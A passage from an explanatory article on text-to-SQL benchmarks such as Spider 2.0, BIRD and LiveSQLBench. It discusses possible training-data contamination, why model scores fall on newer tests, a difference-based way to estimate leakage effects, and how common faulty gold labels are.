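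The ranking may also reflect contamination. In December 2024, XLANG Lab released the answers to all the questions, along with a small number of gold queries, so that people could score their own systems. Two weeks later it advised against training on those queries. The best systems' scores on BIRD, an older and supposedly easier benchmark whose final test data remain hidden, were in the 80s at last report. Faulty labels complicate this comparison too, so it is a reason to look for leaks but not evidence of one.

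LiveSQLBench is a newer benchmark with several releases. Its large version has 480 tasks on 18 databases, each with about 1,000 columns in 54 tables. Some tasks require a system to change the database instead of just retrieving data, and test cases check whether it made the change correctly. The benchmark also includes business rules that change, so a system that relies on an old definition may fail. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed only one score, 40.2 percent for MiniMax M3, which is weak evidence of what the strongest systems can do.

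Unlike both of these, BIRD-Interact, by BIRD's makers, tests whether a system can detect that it lacks information. The user's first request is ambiguous, and the system can ask a simulated user to clarify it before writing the query.

### Why scores fall on new data

DAIL-SQL's accuracy fell from 57.4 percent on BIRD to 2.2 percent on Spider 2.0-Snow, which has longer queries and larger databases and is less likely to have been in GPT-4o's training data. Its questions may also be less clear and its labels worse. To find out how much each factor contributes to the drop, researchers have to change one while keeping the others fixed.

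| Possible cause | Informative comparison |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Old and new questions of equal difficulty |
| Harder queries | Simple and complex questions about the same database |
| Larger databases | The same question with all the tables and with only the relevant ones |
| Unclear questions | The same question before and after clarification |
| Faulty labels | The same outputs scored with the original and the corrected answers |

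Equal difficulty is hard to guarantee, but a second test-taker who cannot have seen either test can help. Let A be the model under suspicion and B the test-taker without prior exposure. If the change in difficulty affects both equally, the effect of leakage on A's score is:

`leakage effect = (A_old − A_new) − (B_old − B_new)`

Ranaldi and colleagues' annotators could serve as B. GPT-3.5 scored 16 points higher on Spider's easy questions than on Termite's, while the annotators scored 3 points lower on Spider than on Termite overall, so the effect is 19 points. This figure is too crude to rely on because the annotators chose between queries, while the model had to write them. Another language model would be a better B, but any model good enough to be useful has probably seen Spider.

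Spiesberger and colleagues avoided this problem by training copies of the same model with and without duplicates and giving them the same test, so harder questions could not explain the difference in scores. Such experiments are affordable only for small models, and the results may not carry over to large ones.

Spider 2.0 offers partial evidence about the other causes. On Spider 2.0-Snow, o1-preview correctly answered 40 percent of the questions with short gold queries and 16 percent of those with long ones, so complexity clearly matters. But "short" means fewer than 80 words and symbols, which would be very long in the original Spider. In a sample of 300 errors by agents, XLANG Lab attributed 28 percent to choosing the wrong tables or columns. Database size was therefore a serious obstacle, but XLANG Lab attributed 36 percent of the errors to mistakes in the analysis itself, such as ranking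 by the wrong quantity.

Missing knowledge of SQL functions seems to have mattered less. When the researchers added documentation for the functions each question needed, DAIL-SQL's accuracy with GPT-4o on another version of the test rose only from 5.7 to 5.9 percent. In April 2025 XLANG Lab also published a list of the relevant tables for each question. Running a system with and without this list would show how much of the system's difficulty comes from searching a large database.

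Researchers need to check the labels before making any of these comparisons, because a high error rate could hide the effect of everything else. Jin and colleagues found an error rate of 62.8 percent in Spider 2.0-Snow's public gold queries. A new benchmark's labels may well be worse than those of the test it replaces, because fewer users have had the chance to report mistakes.
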